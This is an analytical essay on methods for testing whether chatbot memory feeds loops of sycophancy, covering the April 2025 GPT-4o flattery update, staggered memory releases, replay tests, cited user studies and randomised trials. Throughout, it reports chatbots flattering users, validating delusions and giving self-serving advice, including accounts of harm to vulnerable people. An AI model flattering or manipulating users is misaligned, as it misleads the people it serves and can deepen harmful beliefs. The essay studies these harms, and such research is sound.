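After 8 May 2025, paying ChatGPT users in Europe could let the chatbot refer to their past chats, but they had to switch the feature on themselves. Those who did may already have been more attached to the chatbot than those who did not. Outside Europe, the feature was on by default for everyone who had memory enabled. The fairest comparison is between everyone who was given the feature by default and everyone who was not, whatever they did with the setting afterwards. If 80% of the first group kept it on and the group's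 flattery rate rose by 0.8 points, the effect on those who kept it on would be about 0.8/0.8 = 1.0 point, provided the release did not affect the others.

This approach also deals with people who turn memory off later. Callaway and Sant'Anna assume that nobody who has received a treatment ever loses it, which is true of being offered memory but not of using it. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) presents a method for treatments that can fall as well as rise, and stresses that analysts should compare groups with the same starting level. In April 2025 some accounts already had saved memories switched on and others did not, so an analyst should compare accounts that started with the same setting. But no estimator can correct for the reason people opt out, and a user who switches memory off because the chatbot flatters too much is reacting to the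 outcome.

### Two changes in 15 days

The April 2025 release looks like the best natural experiment among the memory releases because it was large and automatic, but the sycophantic GPT-4o update came 15 days later.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

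OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and people seemed to like the new model in a small A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all of these. A staggered rollout has the same weakness if the company measures only whether people like the feature.

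OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The update therefore ran at full strength for only a few days, but those days fall in the middle of the period used to compare users with and without the new memory feature.

The update cancels out only if it reached both groups equally and had the same effect on each. The table uses invented figures to show what happens otherwise. Both groups start at 4%, memory normally adds one percentage point, and the update adds six.

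| What the update does | With new memory | Without it | Estimated effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.0 |
| Affects both groups equally | 11.0% | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| Affects both, but memory adds a further 1.5 points | 12.5% | 10.0% | 2.5 |
| Reaches only 80% of sessions without new memory | 11.0% | 8.8% | 2.2 |

Both failures are plausible. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though perhaps not broadly. OpenAI also wrote in the update's release note that it was "optimizing when it saves memories", so the same update may have changed both how sycophantic the chatbot was and what it stored.

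Unequal reach is a particular danger when comparing paying users with free ones. In May 2025, free users who reached their limit on GPT-4o moved to a smaller model. If this also happened in April, those users had less exposure to the sycophantic version. Paying users gained access to GPT-4.1 on 14 May, while free users were still waiting for the memory feature, so after that date the comparison partly measures the difference between models.

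Paying users in Europe are a better control group because they were on the same plans, and OpenAI mentions no regional exception for the update. An analyst could combine the two comparisons. For example, flattery outside Europe might rise by 1.5 points among paying users and 0.5 among free users, a difference of 1.0. In Europe, where neither group has the new feature, the rises might be 0.7 and 0.5, a difference of 0.2. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 0.8 points. This removes anything that affected paying users everywhere, such as access to a new model, or everyone in Europe. It does not remove an interaction between the update and the new memory feature, because only one of the four groups had both.

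Restricting the analysis to the two weeks before the update would avoid the problem but leave little time for a loop to develop. In the earlier example, a person with two sessions a week would show an increase of only about 0.4 points by then, compared with 2.4 points after 20 sessions. Some confounding is possible even within those two weeks, because on 16 April OpenAI released two new reasoning models and began to let ChatGPT use memories when it searched the web.

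### Gradual release and early knowledge

OpenAI's dates usually mark the start of a release, and a gradual release can look like a loop in the data. If memory raises each user's risk by a constant one point but reaches another quarter of the group each week, the estimates for the first four weeks will be 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.0. The estimates rise even though each user's risk stays the same after they receive the feature.

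A provider can avoid self-selection by counting from the date each account became eligible for a memory feature, rather than the date the feature first worked, because some users had to act before it would work. In June 2025, for example, free users needed a recent version of the mobile app, and people who update their apps promptly probably use them more.

The method also assumes that people do not change their behaviour because they expect the release. This seems a minor problem for the 10 April 2025 release because, according to Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at a new feature early that morning and revealed it only hours later. Users who were still waiting afterwards had more time to react. Some free users may have bought a subscription to get the new memory, and counting them as paying users would move the keenest people from one group to the other during the study.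 The analyst can prevent this by grouping everyone by the plan they had in March. This grouping does not stop impatient users from pasting old chats into new ones, which would make the groups more alike and the estimate too small.

### Families who date a crisis to April 2025

Some people are already convinced that the April release did harm. Futurism spoke to a man whose former wife came to believe that she had found spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He mentioned the date of the memory release in a phone call with another man, who was losing his wife to similar beliefs, and the other man said that it "aligns perfectly". Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine learning researcher, described an obsession with ChatGPT that lasted about six months. He had told it about his childhood in an abusive religious community, and he says its replies took on a religious tone and dwelt on painful memories.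 He felt manipulated and could find no explanation "other than the long-term memory".

In a lawsuit, the family of Austin Gordon, a Colorado man who died by suicide, alleges that GPT-4o's expanded memory stored information about him to create deeper intimacy. Futurism reports that in his last conversation the chatbot mentioned earlier conversations about his childhood and interests. OpenAI has defended its safety efforts and says that its newer models are less sycophantic. Although the logs show that information passed between his sessions, we can't tell from them what the chatbot would have written without that information.

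These accounts are worth taking seriously as evidence of how memory can affect someone. Several people told Futurism that after the release ChatGPT suddenly felt like a close friend who knew them. This specific change suggests that memory may increase attachment as well as repeat old claims.

The two husbands' accounts are much weaker evidence about timing. One husband suggested the date and the other agreed, so the second account is not independent. The two men also found each other because their stories were alike. If 100 unrelated crises began at random over a year, about eight would begin in the month after any given date, and those families would have good reason to notice the coincidence. The sycophantic update was also released that month, and few people could say a year later whether their marriage began to fail on 12 April or 27 April.

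The release dates allow a better test. If either wife had a free account, she did not get the feature that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats until June 2025, so it cannot explain a change in April. Researchers could run the same check on a larger group of harmed users, using the dates in their chat logs instead of their families' recollections. If the feature helped to cause the crises, they should cluster after 10 April among paying users outside Europe and after 3 June among free users. If they cluster in late April in both groups, the sycophantic update is the more likely cause. Researchers would not need to know how many people use ChatGPT, because they would be comparing dates rather than rates, but they would need far more than 19 cases.

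### A study of the June 2026 release

The release of June 2026 offers a cleaner comparison than April 2025, because it began with paying users in one country. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, on 28 May and again on 24 June, which leaves almost three weeks between the memory release on 4 June and the next model update. A provider with access to the records could proceed as follows:

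1. Assign every account to a plan and country as they stood on 3 June, and keep accounts that later close or change plan.
2. Compare paying users in the US with paying users in other English-speaking countries, so that the judge scores the same language in both groups.
3. Score sessions from March to 23 June for the whole behaviour cluster, with the dates and countries hidden from the judge.
4. Estimate the effects with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, counting both days and sessions from each account's eligibility date.
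5. Repeat the analysis on something that memory should not change, such as errors in simple arithmetic, as Padilla and colleagues did with email and shopping.

An apparent effect on arithmetic would mean that the groups differed in something other than memory. As another check, the provider could divide users by how often they chatted before June, since a loop should grow faster in calendar time among people who chat every day. If memory affects who keeps using ChatGPT, the provider would also need the bounds described in the previous section.

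This study can only compare two memory systems, because the June release replaced one with another that updates old entries. The new system could reduce flattery that came from stale notes while increasing flattery from new ones. An estimate near zero would show that the two systems produce similar amounts of flattery, but memory could still be harmful under both.

### Using the sycophantic update as a test

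A loop and a memory that is filling up both produce growth, so neither release lets us tell them apart. A change in the chatbot's earlier behaviour that had nothing to do with the user would. The GPT-4o update was such a change, because it made the chatbot more flattering to everyone for a few days.

If a user had three sessions during those days, and the chance of flattery in each was 50% instead of 5%, the user would have had on average 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 extra flattering sessions. In the loop from the earlier example, each flattering session adds two percentage points to the rate in later sessions, so the user's rate after the rollback would be about 2.7 points higher than without the update. If memory were only filling up, with no loop, the update would make no lasting difference, because three sessions would leave the same notes about the user whether or not the chatbot flattered the user.

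Because the full-strength update covered a weekend, an analyst could use records from before April to separate people who normally chatted at weekends from those who normally chatted on weekdays. The analyst could then compare how much each group's flattery rate changed between 10–23 April and 30 April–7 May. If the loop exists, the rate should rise more among the weekend users, and the gap between the groups should be larger outside Europe, where the chatbot could refer to paying users' past chats, than inside it. The groups should be based on earlier habits because people who enjoyed the update may have chatted more during it.

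With 10,000 unrelated sessions in each of the eight combinations of habit, region and period, the margin of error would be about ±1.2 points. A difference of 2.7 points would be clear, but the real one would probably be smaller, because many weekday users used the new model on the Friday. Users in Europe could also have saved memories of the flattery, which would shrink the gap between the regions. And if the update changed how often ChatGPT saved memories, more ordinary notes could cause a rise after the rollback. OpenAI could check this by counting the notes each group saved during those days and reading a sample to see how many repeated the chatbot's praise.

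## Testing the link directly by replay and randomised memory

A provider controls what goes into each prompt, so it can test a loop without waiting for a convenient release date. It can replay a recorded request with the carrier altered or removed, or run a trial that gives memory to a random half of its users and follows everyone for weeks. Replay is faster, and no user sees the altered answers, but only a trial can show how people react to them.

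### Rerunning one request with different memories

Replay starts from a saved copy of everything the model received: the user's message, the memory text, any custom instructions and the system prompt. The provider also needs the same version of the model. For Ruth's pension question, the test would go as follows:

1. Run the question many times with her real memory.
2. Run it equally often with no memory, but keep the standing instructions on how to use memory.
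3. Run it with another user's memory of similar length.
4. Run it with Ruth's memory minus the line that calls her a gifted analyst.
5. Shuffle the answers and have a judge score them without knowing which memory produced them.

The results might look like this.

| Memory in the prompt | Answers that tell Ruth she needs no adviser |
|---|---|
| Ruth's own | 40% |
| None | 10% |
| Another user's | 15% |
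| Ruth's own without the "gifted analyst" line | 18% |

In this invented example, Ruth's memory adds 30 percentage points. Another user's memory adds only five, so most of the effect depends on the content of Ruth's notes. Removing one line from them reduces the effect by 22 points, with a margin of error of about ±12 points if each condition has 100 answers. A study of the average effect across thousands of users could use just one or two runs per user.

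If two notes repeat the same compliment, deleting only one may change nothing, even though together they cause the whole effect. The analyst should therefore remove all the copies at once before testing them one at a time.

The best message to replay is the first in a session. The user writes later messages in response to the chatbot's earlier answers, so the recorded chat already contains effects of the memory that the analyst wants to remove.

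### A test on 38 students' histories

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* comes close to this design with real people's data. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a study chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other Reddit users. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

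The models answered with no context, with a student's own chats, and with a memory profile a model extracted from those chats. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with own chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
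| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A fourth condition used machine-written chats of the same length that were unrelated to the student. These raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In GPT 4.1 Mini, the student's own chats had no more effect than the unrelated ones. A replay that compared only real memory with no memory would have made the student's history look like the cause.

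The large effects of the memory profiles are also hard to interpret, because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. The researchers suggest that such instructions may matter more than the context itself. They could have tested this by running the instruction with an empty profile. The Llama results are the least reliable, because 38% of the students' chat histories made the model produce gibberish and the researchers had to discard them.

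The researchers supplied the dilemmas, so the study does not show how memory affected the questions students asked next. It also does not separate what the students said about themselves from what the chatbot said about them. It is good evidence that a memory built from real chats can make some models more sycophantic, but it does not test whether earlier sycophancy shaped that memory.

### Following a note from one session to another

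To answer that question, the provider has to record each note's source, including the session, message and speaker. In Ruth's case, the records might look like this.

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | In session 1, the chatbot calls her idea a striking and original discovery |
| Stored note | Note 14 calls her a gifted analyst and gives that reply as its source |
| Retrieval | The prompt for session 3 includes note 14 |
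| Later behaviour | In session 3, the chatbot tells her she can manage without an adviser |

These records show the order of events, and replaying session 3 without note 14 tests whether the note made a difference. The provider can also test whether the compliment in session 1 led to the note, by replacing it with a neutral reply and running the memory program on both versions of the chat. Suppose the program writes a note like this in 60% of runs after the compliment and 10% after the neutral reply. The compliment then raises the chance of a note by 50 percentage points. If the note raises the chance of bad advice by 22 points, the compliment raises it by 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11, or 11 points, in each later session that would retrieve the note if it existed.

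A system like OpenAI's "dreaming" merges many chats, so one line of memory may have several sources. The provider could rebuild the whole memory without session 1. It would have to run the rebuild several times with that session and several times without it, because the wording would vary between runs anyway.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used source records in *HUSH-Bench* to study how models handle sensitive memories. They wrote 2,400 ordinary requests for ten fictional people and planted one marked private disclosure in the history behind each request. In one case, the user asks for a quiet Saturday plan to help her feel like herself again. Her history mentions painting, cycling, her gender transition and a support group. A restrained answer suggests sketching and a bike ride, while an intrusive one brings up the support group.

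Four models answered each request with no memory, with the full history, and with notes from three memory systems. Answers without memory averaged 0.3 or less on a 0-to-100 scale of unrequested use of the user's history. With memory, GPT-5.4-mini averaged between 8.9 and 26.6, depending on the system, and the other three models between 51.3 and 83.0. Low scores are expected without memory, because a model can't bring up a history it doesn't have. The no-memory runs matter much more when testing for flattery, since models also flatter users whose history they don't have.

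The three memory systems retrieved the marked disclosure in only 23.0% to 30.3% of cases, but its absence made no clear difference to the scores. With Mem0's notes, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 75.2 when the disclosure was in the prompt and 71.0 when it was not. Xu and colleagues explain that other sensitive notes or summaries could still be in the prompt. Similarly, a detector that traced only the line about Ruth's gift could miss a loop kept going by other notes, so the provider needs to record the source of every note.

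Their results also make another user's memory harder to use as a control. Sensitive notes from a different person's history produced average scores from 7.4 to 63.0, and for two models the scores were higher than with only the user's own disclosure. Harmless preferences produced scores of no more than 2.0. The borrowed memory should therefore resemble the user's own in subject and tone as well as length.

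### What fixed words leave out

Replay tests one part of the loop at a time, because the user's messages stay fixed. If the chatbot had questioned the lunar cycle in session 1, Ruth might have dropped the idea and never asked for a letter to the traders' association. Replay can't show this, since her recorded messages still include the request.

Memory can change what people write. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) compared two stress-management chatbots, one of which had a memory of measurements from the user's wearable device. People who used that chatbot wrote 0.56 standard deviations more about their bodies, although the groups did not differ significantly in their use of distress or emotion words. A replay of either group's messages would have missed the difference. A language model could play the user and respond to the altered answers, but this would bring back all the problems of benchmarks with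 invented users.

Replay is also weak when the user carries the loop between sessions. The provider can reword Ruth's question, "Given the lunar cycle, how much stock should I order?", to leave out the moon, and measure how much the answer changes. But this does not show whether an earlier chat led her to mention the lunar cycle.

### Giving memory to users at random

A randomised trial lets users react to the chatbot's replies. The provider randomly assigns each user to have memory on or off, which makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. Releasing memory by plan or country does not do this. Users can still leave the two groups at different rates, so the corrections for attrition are still needed.

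Delayed access is the easiest version to run. Half the users get memory now and the rest get it in, say, three months. The comparison ends when the second group gets the feature, so it would miss a loop that takes a year to develop. A permanent group without memory avoids this, but its members go without a useful feature for the whole study. The provider could keep the group small and let people leave it, as long as it still counts them in their original group.

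With users' consent, the provider could also let the memory program write notes for the group without memory but never put them into a prompt. If using memory leads to more praise and more notes about that praise, the notes for the group with memory should come to contain more of the chatbot's compliments than the other group's notes. This would test, with real users, the step that the memory benchmarks leave out.

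Switching the same user's memory on and off needs fewer people than comparing separate groups, but it fails when effects persist after a switch. Suppose memory raises a user's flattery rate from 5% to 9%. In the week after the provider switches it off, the rate falls only to 7% because the user still expects praise and asks for it. Comparing the two weeks gives an effect of 2 points instead of 4. If the provider deletes the saved notes at each switch, a loop through memory has to start again from nothing. If it keeps them, the next period with memory starts with the old notes. Drug trials leave a gap between periods for the drug to leave the body, but nobody knows how long a gap would be needed for a user's beliefs to fade.

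Even a good trial of memory can't easily distinguish a loop from a memory that is filling up. To tell them apart, the provider can randomise the behaviour itself. Half the users would get a less flattering version of the chatbot for five sessions, and then everyone would use the same version. If this lowered the flattery rate from 20% to 5%, each user in that half would have 0.75 fewer flattering sessions on average. In the earlier example of a loop, each flattering session adds two percentage points to the later rate, so the group's rate would stay about 1.5 points lower afterwards. With 50,000 unrelated sessions per group, the margin of error on that difference would be about ±0.5 points. If the difference also appeared among users without memory, the users themselves would be carrying the effect from one session to the next.

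### Why MemUse could not find a loop

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) describes a four-month study of Luke, an AI diary companion whose memory was changed at random from session to session. In the simplest of the seven conditions, Luke had only a summary of earlier chats. The other six added either between 10% and 100% of the user's most important earlier messages or a search through them. Forty people took part, and the analysis of satisfaction covers 1,270 sessions from 29 of them.

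Accuracy on standard memory tests rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the most memory. Satisfaction hardly changed, with each condition's average within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary-only average. Sumida and colleagues point out that, because every condition included the summary, this result concerns the value of extra memory and not of memory as a whole.

Randomly switching between conditions is a bigger problem for detecting a loop. Luke's program wrote a new summary after every session and put it into the next prompt. If extra memory led Luke to praise someone on Monday, the summary could carry that praise into Tuesday's session, whatever Tuesday's condition was. The seven conditions would then look alike even if memory was affecting all of them.

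Satisfaction is also the wrong outcome to measure, because a loop that increases flattery could raise it. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best. The analysis of *MemUse* also left out nine people whose ratings barely varied. That makes sense when studying changes in ratings, but someone who gives every session full marks may be the kind of user a loop study is meant to find.

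In the study, GPT-4.1-mini had all the earlier messages in its prompt. It answered 78.8% of direct questions about them correctly, but mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts when the user alluded to them in conversation. A source record showing that a note was in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model used it. A note can also affect an answer without appearing in it, so it is better to compare answers with and without the note than to search them for its words.

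### Trials lasting days or weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Because they did not vary memory, the trial can't show how memory affects these outcomes.

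Two later trials did vary memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomised whether the chatbot had access to earlier chats, whether the conversations were emotional or political, and how relationship-seeking its behaviour was. Memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which reviews that trial, adds that memory did make people see the chatbot more as a friend than a tool.

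Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a second reason to distrust ratings. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Someone who looked only at these ratings would have concluded that the effect was wearing off.

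In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, 992 people had five daily sessions of relationship advice with a chatbot. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile from a survey, and a third's received no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but memory did not speed this up. The number of personal details they shared rose by about 0.16 per session without memory and 0.25 with it. This result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests, so it needs repeating. If it holds, memory encourages people to share more details for the chatbot to remember, which would make loops more likely.

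The trial also shows why the instructions have to be the same in every group. After the first session, people in the memory group were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than those without personalisation, although the chatbot had no earlier sessions to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the instructions to personalise, which the memory group's chatbot already had.

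The best evidence that the user alone can carry an effect from one session to the next comes from the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots described earlier. The researchers reset the chat after every conversation, so the chatbot remembered nothing. People who used the sycophantic version still felt more understood as the weeks went on, and this feeling grew faster than it did with a neutral version. The change was small, and it was in a feeling rather than a false belief.

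None of these trials tested whether memory makes a chatbot more sycophantic from one session to the next. They also provide little evidence about which effects last after the chats stop. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) surveyed people again four weeks after a 21-day trial, and 86% of those who had finished it replied. A trial of behaviour loops could include a similar follow-up to see whether changes in users last after the chats stop.

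### Leaving a suspected harm in place

A provider that suspects that memory harms people has to justify leaving it on for half the users in a trial. One defence is that those users would have had memory anyway, so the trial adds no risk and protects the other half. This is reasonable while the evidence of harm is weak, but becomes less so as that evidence grows. It would not justify making a chatbot more flattering to test whether users become deluded, though reducing flattery for randomly chosen users is much easier to defend.

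Switching off all memory also carries risks, because participants would lose the protection of OpenAI's safety summaries. The trial should keep those summaries on for everyone and switch off only ordinary memory.

Consent is difficult because people who know that a study is about flattery may start looking for it. Akbulut and colleagues told participants their condition and the purpose of the study afterwards, and let them withdraw their data. In a pilot with 119 people, the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers changed its instructions for every group. This was right for the participants, but it meant the main trial gave less evidence of how an uncorrected chatbot behaves.

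Researchers should not leave a harmful note in place for the sake of the data. If they find someone in a dangerous loop, they should remove the note and offer help, then keep the person in the original group and count the intervention as an outcome. Otherwise, the group with the most interventions might look the healthiest.

The researchers should also write stopping rules before the trial starts, and an independent committee should apply them. If the committee checks the results five times and stops whenever p falls below 0.05, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of a harmless feature. A threshold of about 0.016 at each check lowers this to 5%. The committee may reasonably accept more false alarms when the possible harm is severe. It should be more reluctant to stop the trial when memory appears beneficial, since people may enjoy the first weeks of a loop that harms them later.

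Memory may be unsafe even if a trial never triggers its stopping rule. If none of 1,000 users with memory turned on comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, or 1.5 million people in a product with 500 million users.
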